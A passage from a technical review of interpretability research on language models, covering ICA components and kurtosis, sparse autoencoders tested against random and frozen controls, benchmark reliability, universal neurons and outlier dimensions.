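| 2 to 10 | 26 | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 or more | 114 | 104 | 8 | 2 |

Nearly Gaussian components were much harder to label. Above a kurtosis of 2, higher kurtosis made little difference. Annotators gave high-confidence labels to 85% of the middle group and 91% of the top group. These results support using kurtosis to discard nearly Gaussian directions, but not to rank the rest. Even the case for discarding them needs a blind test, because the lowest group has only ten components and the annotators could see their kurtosis.

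Such a test would mix ICA components with principal components and random directions, hide where each one came from, and ask several people to label them all. *ICA Lens* appears to have no published replication or critique as of early December 2026.

*DV-Lens* (2026) extends the comparison of kurtosis to more models. It compares directions derived from the parameters of 21 models with matched random Gaussian directions. In a group of eight models, the derived directions had an excess kurtosis 2.55 higher on average than the matched ones. Each derived direction was an average for a known concept, so the result shows that meaningful directions tend to have heavy tails, but not the converse.

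### How much context a component needs

A component can be easy to label because it responds to a single word. Liu and Han therefore measured how much of the preceding text each component depends on, and called this its effective receptive field. For each component, they took the examples that scored more than half of its maximum, usually about 20. They gave the model only the final token of each example, then the final two, and so on up to 11. They recorded the shortest stretch for which the component was again among the 15 strongest at that token, with the same sign, and averaged these lengths.

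Most components in the early layers needed only one or a few tokens. Components that needed more context became more common in deeper layers, and those that needed the most were often concentrated in the middle layers. In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with Spearman correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

In GPT-2, the component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs one token, the word itself. Another component responds when a document repeats an earlier kind of section header, as when "Section 2" follows "Section 1". It has a kurtosis of 23 and needs about eight tokens. The model has to relate the current text to something earlier to recognize the repetition, but a ranking by kurtosis would still place "after" far above the section-header component.

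The labels of the 150 components show the same pattern. Of the 19 components with a kurtosis of at least 100, 16 responded mainly to a particular word or symbol. The median kurtosis was about 45 for all components of this kind, compared with 13 for the 15 components that followed a document's topic or general style, such as cryptography or immigration policy. Annotators still gave high-confidence labels to 13 of those 15, so people could usually name broad themes when they had enough text to look at.

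Liu and Han use the link between kurtosis and context to explain why automatic descriptions of SAE latents tend to work better when kurtosis is high. A short extract is enough to identify a component that responds to a single word, but a component that depends on a whole paragraph may look random in a short extract. Heavy tails may therefore partly indicate that a component is local and easy to describe, and such components are not necessarily the most important ones in the model.

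One exception is a Qwen component, tentatively labelled as a memorised string in computer code, that has a kurtosis of 184 but could not be recovered from 11 tokens. Another is a Gemma component for the Turkish language, which has a broad meaning but needs just over one token on average, because a fragment of a Turkish word is often enough to identify the language.

The measure itself may also create part of the correlation. Suppose shortening the text halves a component's score. A component that falls from 20 standard deviations to 10 will almost certainly stay among the top 15, but one that falls from 4 to 2 probably won't, because about 35 of 768 Gaussian scores would exceed 2 in absolute value by chance. High-kurtosis components tend to reach more extreme scores, so they can lose more before leaving the top 15. Liu and Han call the measure a heuristic and propose testing it with other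 criteria.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar split between local and broad features using a different method, which gives each feature its own timescale. Fast features tracked the nearby words, while slow features tracked the broader meaning of the text.

### Predicting categories and changing activations

Liu and Han also tested the components on categories other people had defined. The first test, sparse probing, checks whether a few components are enough to recognise a category, such as world news among news articles. The test program selects the components whose average values differ most between articles inside and outside the category, trains a simple classifier on those components alone, and tests it on new articles.

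On eight data sets, ICA was competitive with public SAEs, even though the SAEs offered far more latents to choose from. ICA consistently beat PCA and ITDA, an alternative that takes less compute than training an SAE. The advantage over PCA is good evidence that the shape of a distribution is more useful than its variance for finding directions that match human categories.

The comparison with SAEs is harder to interpret, because ICA whitens the activations and most SAEs don't. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model. Whitening raised sparse-probing accuracy from about 76% to 81%, though the SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly less well. Some of ICA's success may therefore come from how it prepares the data rather than from its search for non-Gaussian directions.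 Separating the two effects would require training SAEs on activations normalised and whitened in the same way.

The second test sets the components most closely linked to a category to zero, then measures how much this harms a classifier for that category and classifiers for other categories. ICA did better than public SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of components. When it removed more, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better.

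However, removing the same number of features takes away a larger share of the ICA features than of the SAE latents. The test treats the two ends of each ICA component as separate features, which gives at most 1,536 for GPT-2, while the SAEs have many more latents. Removing 500 would therefore take away about a third of GPT-2's ICA features, which makes it harder to avoid damaging other categories.

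Whitening may affect scores on this test too. In Sarawatula and Klindt's experiments, it raised the score from 0.021 to 0.098 for one type of SAE but made no significant difference for another. Liu and Han cite an audit by David Chanin, who warned that the test is sensitive to its settings. Because the test measures the effect on classifiers, it doesn't show whether removing a component changes what the model writes.

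### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

For each component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE latent with the closest direction, measured by absolute cosine similarity, where 1 means that the two lie along the same line. Most components had a moderately close match. In the audited samples, the median best match in each model was about 0.43, and the closest matches were between 0.68 and 0.75.

The component with the weakest match in the GPT-2 sample had a best match of 0.10. The best match among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically be about 0.15, so this component has no real counterpart in the SAE. The "after" component had a best match of 0.44, with the SAE latent that was also the most active on the component's strongest example. ICA and SAEs therefore find some of the same structure, but neither set of directions contains the other.

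ICA components and SAE latents also respond differently within a sentence. Liu and Han compared them on a sentence about someone depositing a check at a bank. Most of the SAE latents they plotted were active on one token or a short phrase, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This is only one example, but it suggests that ICA finds more than isolated words, even though its components have high kurtosis.

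Researchers can use a close match to check a label. In Gemma, an ICA component labelled "female-centered narrative" had a match of 0.73 with a latent that a public database describes as positive affirmations and encouragement. The latent's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel, beauty and cheese. It fell to 77 when the sentence was about a man, and to 41 when the man loved cars, football and video games. Liu and Han conclude that the latent tracks gendered narrative more than encouragement. But changing the hobbies lowered the activation more than changing the person's sex did, so the latent may respond to the hobbies, and neither label has been shown to be right.

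## Sparse autoencoders and their random controls

ICA can find at most one component per activation dimension, or 768 in GPT-2 Small. A language model that can write about chess, cancer and Turkish grammar probably distinguishes far more than 768 things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow for this by having more latents than dimensions, often 16 to 64 times as many. Most of these latents seem easy to label, so several groups have tested whether SAEs with random parts, or SAEs trained on models that have learned nothing, produce latents that look just as good.

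### More features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues explored in 2022, a network stores each feature as a direction, and it has more features than dimensions. An activation x is then

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than the number of dimensions n, and almost all the strengths a are zero for any one token.

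Only n directions can be perpendicular to one another in n dimensions, so the features have to overlap, though not by much. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n. If k features are active with strength 1, the value along an inactive feature's direction is about √(k/n) in size instead of zero. In 1,000 dimensions, this interference is about 0.1 with ten active features and 0.7 with 500. A feature of strength 1 is easy to detect against interference of 0.1 but not against 0.7, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

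An SAE tries to recover the features from the activations. Its encoder computes a value for each latent, zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). A negative bias bᵢ acts as a threshold that removes weak interference. The decoder gives each latent a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, plus a constant. Training minimises

(squared length of x − x̂) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

This is the sparse coding objective, except that the encoder computes the weights in one step instead of optimizing them separately for each data point. Newer types control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK limits the average number kept per activation across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

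Sparsity should recover the features if they often occur alone, because the dictionary with the lowest penalty then has latents that point along them. Suppose an activation of length 1 lies along a true feature. A latent with the same direction reconstructs it with a value of 1, for a penalty of λ. Two latents at 45 degrees on either side need a value of 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

For nested concepts, however, the sparsity penalty favours combining features. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular features, and both have strength 1 whenever a text mentions a dog. Separate latents for them incur a penalty of 2λ, but one latent halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours an "animal" latent that stays off when the animal is a dog. Researchers call this feature absorption. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*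 (2026) lists it among the known problems of SAEs, along with features that split into several latents in larger dictionaries. Someone who saw only the top examples of the "animal" latent would not notice that it misses dogs.

### Early scores and the link with kurtosis

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on two small models from the Pythia family. To score each latent automatically, they had GPT-4 describe it from five passages on which it was strongly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on ten other passages, five with strong activity and five chosen at random. The autointerpretability score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Scores varied widely. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and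 0.19.

On average, SAE latents scored higher than the model's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and ICA components. The lead shrank in later layers. In layer 4 the SAE scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer it had almost no advantage over the alternatives. ICA was the best of the other methods, even though its slow convergence limited it to about 4 million activations. These results support searching for non-Gaussian directions, but they don't show that SAEs find them much better than ICA does.

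Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents with heavier tails were easier to describe. Their table gives a correlation with the interpretability score of 0.15 for kurtosis and 0.20 for skewness, while their text gives 0.24 and 0.19. Either way, kurtosis accounts for only 2% to 6% of the variation in scores, perhaps partly because training had already made nearly all the latents sparse, so they differed less in how heavy their tails were. Kurtosis also made little difference among the clearly non-Gaussian ICA components that Liu and Han labelled.

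Cunningham and colleagues explain the link with the central limit theorem. Interference from many other features adds up to roughly a Gaussian, so a real feature should stand out because of its heavy tail. How much it stands out depends on how crowded the space is.

### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and switched each feature on independently, with about 20 active in each sample. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

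Kurtosis isn't much use in these data because too many features are active at once. If every feature is active in 0.625% of samples, always with strength 1, each has an excess kurtosis of 155. But interference from the other 3,199 features hides almost all of the tail. The formula for mixtures gives an excess kurtosis of only about 0.28 along a true feature direction, compared with 0.14 along a random one. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the features from data of this kind, so an SAE can find sparse features even when the data along their directions are nearly Gaussian. Language models may have less interference, since Liu and Han found clearly higher kurtosis along SAE directions than along random ones.

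The other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none of the true features from the same data. In BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance of the activations, which many users would consider reasonably good. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

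They then let the features differ in frequency, from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In these data, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. The features it misses are the rarest, which have the highest kurtosis.

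Recovery can be better than this. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five types on a larger artificial data set with nested features, using the settings its designers recommend. For almost all the SAEs, the average cosine between matched learned and true directions was between 0.56 and 0.79. The two experiments use different measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but Korznikov and colleagues' very low recovery rates may partly reflect how they trained their SAEs.

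### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each SAE alongside the full one:

- The **frozen decoder** has random output directions that never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- The **frozen encoder** has random input directions that never change. Only the thresholds and the output directions are learned.
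- The **soft-frozen decoder** starts with random output directions, and each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active at a time. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most closely linked to a category, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test replaces some of a token's latent values with those of another token. For example, an edit using values from "Tokyo" would succeed if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still answered that Parisians speak French.

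| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results by comparing the controls with trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The controls' probing score comes from the frozen decoder, while their interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen one, and no single control came this close on all three.

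The frozen-decoder control still has a trained encoder, which helps explain its probing score, because probing uses only the latents' values and those come from the encoder. The decoder's random directions also reflect some structure in the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the covariances of real activations. The result does show that a latent can be useful for classification even if its output direction has no meaning.

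The frozen encoder is a better test of whether random activity can look meaningful. It scored 0.64 in probing, and its lead over guessing was almost two thirds of the trained SAE's. Using labels to choose the best of 73,728 latents evidently accounts for much of a good probing score. But the frozen encoder did far worse on interpretability, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

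The soft-frozen SAE came closest overall, but it can still learn a lot. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. The direction can then consist of 0.8 of the starting direction plus 0.6 of any direction perpendicular to it, so it can reach a cosine of at least 0.6 with almost any true feature. By chance, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of reaching a cosine of 1 with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out a substantial match. The encoder is also unrestricted, so a latent can become active on exactly the right tokens.

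A minimum cosine of 0.95 tests this better than looser limits because it lets a direction turn by only 18 degrees. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These two scores therefore depend little on how closely the output directions match anything in the model.

Korznikov and colleagues based the soft-frozen control on how one SAE trained. After 5% of the steps, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. They suggest that SAEs do well mainly by making small adjustments to a large random dictionary. The early measurements are consistent with this, but they don't show how far the directions move in the remaining 95% of training.

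Trained SAEs usually scored higher than the random controls. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three runs of each version, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. With only three runs, a difference that isn't significant may still be real. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs".

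### Transformers that have learned nothing

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies from before any training, and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one set of random copies, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model.

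Each latent was scored by giving a language model the latent's description and some passages with certain tokens marked, then asking whether the marks were correct. In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The gap was larger in small models.

A further control explains much of this. When Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise at each occurrence, scores fell to about chance. In an ordinary random model, the embedding of "cancer" is meaningless but stays the same each time the word appears, so an SAE can find a direction for "cancer", and anyone who reads its examples can label it correctly.

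Such directions are also very heavy-tailed. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of a text, and every word has a random embedding of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Along the direction of that word's embedding, the word itself has a value of 1, and the other words have values of about 0.03 in magnitude. The excess kurtosis is about 250 because people rarely use the word, even though the model has learned nothing.

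Heap and colleagues raise the first defence of SAEs themselves. Text is already sparse, because most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. A random network may preserve this sparseness or even increase it, as it did in their experiments with small artificial networks. If so, an SAE that finds single-word latents in a random model is describing that model correctly.

Results from board games support this explanation. Heap and colleagues cite work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare or visible in a single move, so a random network doesn't inherit it directly from the input. Earlier researchers had also found that automatic scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

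Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in what the latents responded to. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Scores for how well a description predicts a latent's activity don't reveal this difference, because "the word cancer" can be as accurate a description of one latent as "discussions of serious illness" is of another.

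### Patterns in the top examples

People had found convincing patterns in arbitrary directions years before SAEs became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences with the highest values along each direction they examined in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. Two annotators looked for a pattern within each set of sentences without knowing whether the set contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, 82% of 33 random directions and 14% of 29 random sets of sentences.

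The patterns often changed with the source of the sentences. On the website Quora, one neuron's top examples were all questions about the meaning of a song. On Wikipedia, they were sentences about historical events, beginning with a date, and in novels they were sentences about people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Across the four collections of text, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

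Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. First, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain a cluster of related sentences. Second, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the far end of a direction falls in a different cluster for each collection. The sentences in a cluster do share a pattern, but that pattern may not describe the direction as a whole.

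This is a strong reason to include random directions in any labelling study, such as Liu and Han's study of ICA components. But it doesn't imply that random directions would match Liu and Han's results, because Bolukbasi and colleagues gave each whole sentence a single value and asked only for a shared pattern. Liu and Han's annotators tested labels on new sentences, and a label that described only a local cluster would fail some of those tests.

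### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE recovers the true features of a model, retraining it with a different random seed should give the same latents. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% of latents were shared between such runs. This result casts doubt on any claim that a single SAE lists a model's features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found much more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

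Part of the disagreement comes from different matching rules. Paulo and Belrose compared encoder and decoder directions, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The match rate also depends on the number of latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in a second run fell from 91.8% for SAEs with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768.

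Removing unstable latents in GPT-2 affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings (pieces of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. They mentioned phrases 4% of the time, compared with 32% for stable latents.

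Unstable latents were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. If every latent were simply on or off, these frequencies would give excess kurtoses of about 550 and 220, so a ranking by kurtosis would put the unstable ones first. Real latents vary in strength, so their kurtoses would differ, but rarity is still a poor sign that a latent will reappear.

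Although the individual directions of the unstable latents differed between runs, together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides this shared region along different axes. ICA has the same difficulty with Gaussian sources, because the data determine the subspace they span but not the axes within it.

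Training on more data makes an SAE's latents more reproducible but doesn't necessarily improve its benchmark scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction and probing scores came close to the reference's with much less data. Two SAEs can therefore score almost equally well on these tests with mostly different latents.

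### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Defenders of SAEs can also argue that the tests are too weak to tell a good SAE from a bad one. Chanin's audit gives this argument considerable support. He checked the standard benchmarks by repeating them with different seeds, following SAEs through training, and using artificial data with known features.

Two benchmarks failed badly. The first, which Liu and Han used, tests whether removing components mainly harms the classifier for the matching category. When Chanin removed many latents at once, the score fell with more training, so untrained SAEs scored higher than trained ones. The second measures how well removing latents eliminates a misleading correlation. On the artificial data, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

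Probing was more reliable, but its scores reached their ceiling too early. On the artificial data, classifiers with 16 latents were over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs differed widely in how well they had recovered the true features. Probing scores are also noisy. Chanin estimates that two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.035 on the single-latent probing test before the difference is reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in Korznikov and colleagues' results is smaller than that, and it was not significant in their own statistical test.

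So a random control that nearly matches a trained SAE on these tests doesn't prove that the SAE learned nothing. But the reply equally weakens earlier papers' arguments that SAEs find meaningful features, because those arguments used the same tests.

### Latents with specific effects

Some of the best evidence for SAEs comes from changing individual latents. Cunningham and colleagues found one that was active mostly on apostrophes. When they removed it, the model's prediction of the letter "s", which often follows an apostrophe in words such as "let's", fell the most. The latent's effect therefore matches its name, and none of the scores based on descriptions can establish such a match.

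They also tested sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They replaced latent values with those from a sentence about a different person and measured how close the model's prediction came to its prediction for that other sentence. A given change took fewer replacements with SAE latents than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the penalty seems to have helped.

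Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a method that uses SAEs to find features with more than one dimension. In language models, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles that causally affect the models' behaviour. A single heavy-tailed direction can't capture such a feature. If the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, their values along any direction in the circle's plane have an excess kurtosis of −1.5. A heavy tail over all text can show that a day name is present, but not which day it is. Engels also reports that classifiers trained on SAE latents did not beat those trained on the original activations, and takes this as a sign that SAEs may miss some of the model's true features.

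A latent with a good description may not be useful for steering, either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found that those with higher interpretability scores were only slightly better at steering the models' writing towards a concept (Kendall's τ = 0.30). In a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The link disappeared when the researchers used only the latents that most changed the model's predictions.

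Successful edits also need to be compared with a random control. The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on the editing test, in which an algorithm uses examples to choose which of the thousands of latents to replace. With that many latents, the algorithm can often find a combination that works even if no single latent represents the attribute. The apostrophe result is harder to explain this way because it involved one latent and a specific effect, but one well-chosen example doesn't show how common such latents are.

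### Controls that trained SAEs beat

Several tests from 2026 separate trained SAEs from random controls much more clearly. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to study predictions about clinical trials, a language model wrote passages to fit each feature's name, and the test then paired each feature with passages written for a different one. Random directions and neurons still scored 36% to 66%, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE latents. A low score is better, because a feature that responds to almost any text will also respond to passages that fit its name, even if the name is wrong.

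*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs trained on a small language model with SAEs trained on a random copy of it. The arrangement of their directions differed in all ten pairs of layers, so training an SAE does not by itself produce the structure found in the real model. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't test whether the directions are meaningful.

The most direct test of meaning uses images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two vision models and looked for small groups of latents that matched attributes people had labelled. They then made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the latents matched to "striped belly" should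 switch on and those matched to "plain belly" should switch off. Of the measures they tried, only the matching score and the response to these changes reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

An untrained SAE is easier to beat than a soft-frozen one, whose encoder can learn to detect when an attribute is present. The image pairs would therefore also be a good test for the soft-frozen control. When Klotz and colleagues added latents to the dictionary, the match with people's labels improved, but the response to changed images tended to get worse. With more latents to choose from, it is easier to find some that happen to be active on the right images without representing the attribute. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

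## Neurons, outlier dimensions and dense features in transformers

A language model has its own directions in addition to those a sparse autoencoder learns. Each neuron responds along one direction, and each coordinate of an activation is also a direction. Nobody selected these directions for their heavy tails, so they help test both whether heavy-tailed directions match human concepts and whether directions that match concepts have heavy tails.

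### Neurons that recur across models

A neuron in a transformer projects its input onto a direction by computing a weighted sum, then adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They correlated every neuron in one GPT-2 model with every neuron in four others, which differed only in their random seed, over 100 million tokens. As a control, they rotated each layer's neurons at random and found each neuron's best match among the resulting mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best match among real neurons exceeded its correlation with its best match among the mixtures by more than 0.5 on average.

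In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed as universal, or just over 1%, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small. The universal neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis compared with others in their layer. Other neurons usually had skewness and excess kurtosis of about zero, like a Gaussian. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives similar figures for GPT-2 neurons, with skewness near zero and excess kurtosis of 0.7 on film reviews and 0.9 on encyclopedia entries.

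This is good evidence for the assumption because Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons that recurred across models, regardless of the shape of their distributions. The criterion may still favour rare features. If many neurons respond partly to a common signal, such as position in the text, random mixtures of neurons will also match that signal well. Even a neuron with a perfect match in every other model would then fail if the mixtures reached a correlation of 0.6.

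Gurnee and colleagues write that universal neurons are often interpretable, but they give no percentage. They inspected many by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families. Neurons in the most common family respond to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to an initial letter (18 of the 26 letters have a universal neuron), the previous token, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as places in Japan. Without a matched sample of ordinary neurons, it's unclear how much more often the heavy-tailed ones are interpretable.

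Kurtosis over the vocabulary also helped identify how neurons affect the model's output. One neuron raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening bracket. Both have high kurtosis, but skewness is positive for neurons that promote a few tokens and negative for neurons that suppress a few.

Gurnee and colleagues also counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. If each text is 1,024 tokens long, such an on–off neuron has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000. Its trigger is easy to name but has nothing to do with what the text is about.

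### Using kurtosis to find special axes

The coordinates of an activation can be far more extreme than its neurons. *LLM.int8()* (2022), which developed a way to run models with 8-bit numbers, found that very large values in big transformers cluster in a few coordinates, now called outlier dimensions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 such values across all layers, in only six coordinates. Removing the outliers, which occupied at most seven coordinates, raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

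This is surprising because the coordinates of the residual stream should be arbitrary. Every part of the model reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so rotating the stream and all the matrices to match would change the coordinates without changing the model's behavior.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) uses kurtosis to test whether the residual stream's axes are special. If they are not, each feature should point in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian. A sum of such features also has Gaussian coordinates. The paper therefore computes the kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's activation and averages it over many tokens. An excess kurtosis above zero implies that the axes are special, but a value of zero doesn't prove that they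 aren't.

Elhage and colleagues found that the activations of a model with 1,280 coordinates had excess kurtosis far above zero. A single large coordinate can cause this. If 1,279 coordinates have Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a value of 20, the excess kurtosis is about 71. When the researchers applied the same random rotation to all the activations, the excess kurtosis fell to almost exactly zero, although a rotation removes no information.

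This kurtosis is computed across the coordinates of each activation, not across tokens. A coordinate with a value of 20 at every token makes every activation heavy-tailed, but its value doesn't differ between tokens. Subtracting its mean, as analysts do before ICA, reduces it to zero. An axis that stands out by this measure therefore need not correspond to anything in the text.

The training experiments support this. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and each layer's computations. It performed as well as the same model without the rotation, but the heavy tails disappeared from the residual stream and appeared only along the axes that the layers used for computation. Elhage and colleagues also ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They considered Adam, the algorithm that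 trained the model, the most likely remaining cause, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions.

*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon, an algorithm that updates each weight matrix as a whole. After fine-tuning, the kurtosis of activations was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. This is a weak test of the explanation, because earlier training had already shaped the axes before fine-tuning began.

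Features that people can name also don't have to lie along special axes. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE trained on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model. Almost every latent's weights over the neurons had higher kurtosis than random weights would, so the neuron axes are special. But only about 4% of the latents were well explained by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten. The other 92% were spread over many neurons, and some of these were still easy to interpret.

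### Outlier dimensions that favour common words

Some outlier dimensions have an identifiable function even though they don't stand for a concept. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked the outlier dimensions in two early models, BERT and RoBERTa, to how often tokens occur in the training data. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied the last layer of eight newer models. Each model had between 4 and 38 coordinates that were among the most extreme 1% of values on at least half of all inputs. These coordinates are extreme compared with other coordinates, but they are not sparse over tokens.

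Setting the outlier dimensions to zero reduced the accuracy of next-token prediction from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia 12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model. Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia also predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 inputs and was right 4.7% of the time.

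Macocco and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions steer most of these models towards common words as a sensible default, and that the other coordinates can outweigh them when the context calls for a rarer word. But removing the outlier dimensions made almost no difference in two of the eight models, OPT and Gemma. In a third, StableLM, removing them sharply reduced accuracy but narrowed the range of predicted tokens instead of widening it.

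Outlier dimensions can also carry more specific information. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that, in four small models fine-tuned for a task, a simple threshold on one outlier dimension could perform the task almost as well as the whole model. Fine-tuning may have put that information there, so the result doesn't show that the dimension had a recognisable meaning beforehand.

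### Massive activations

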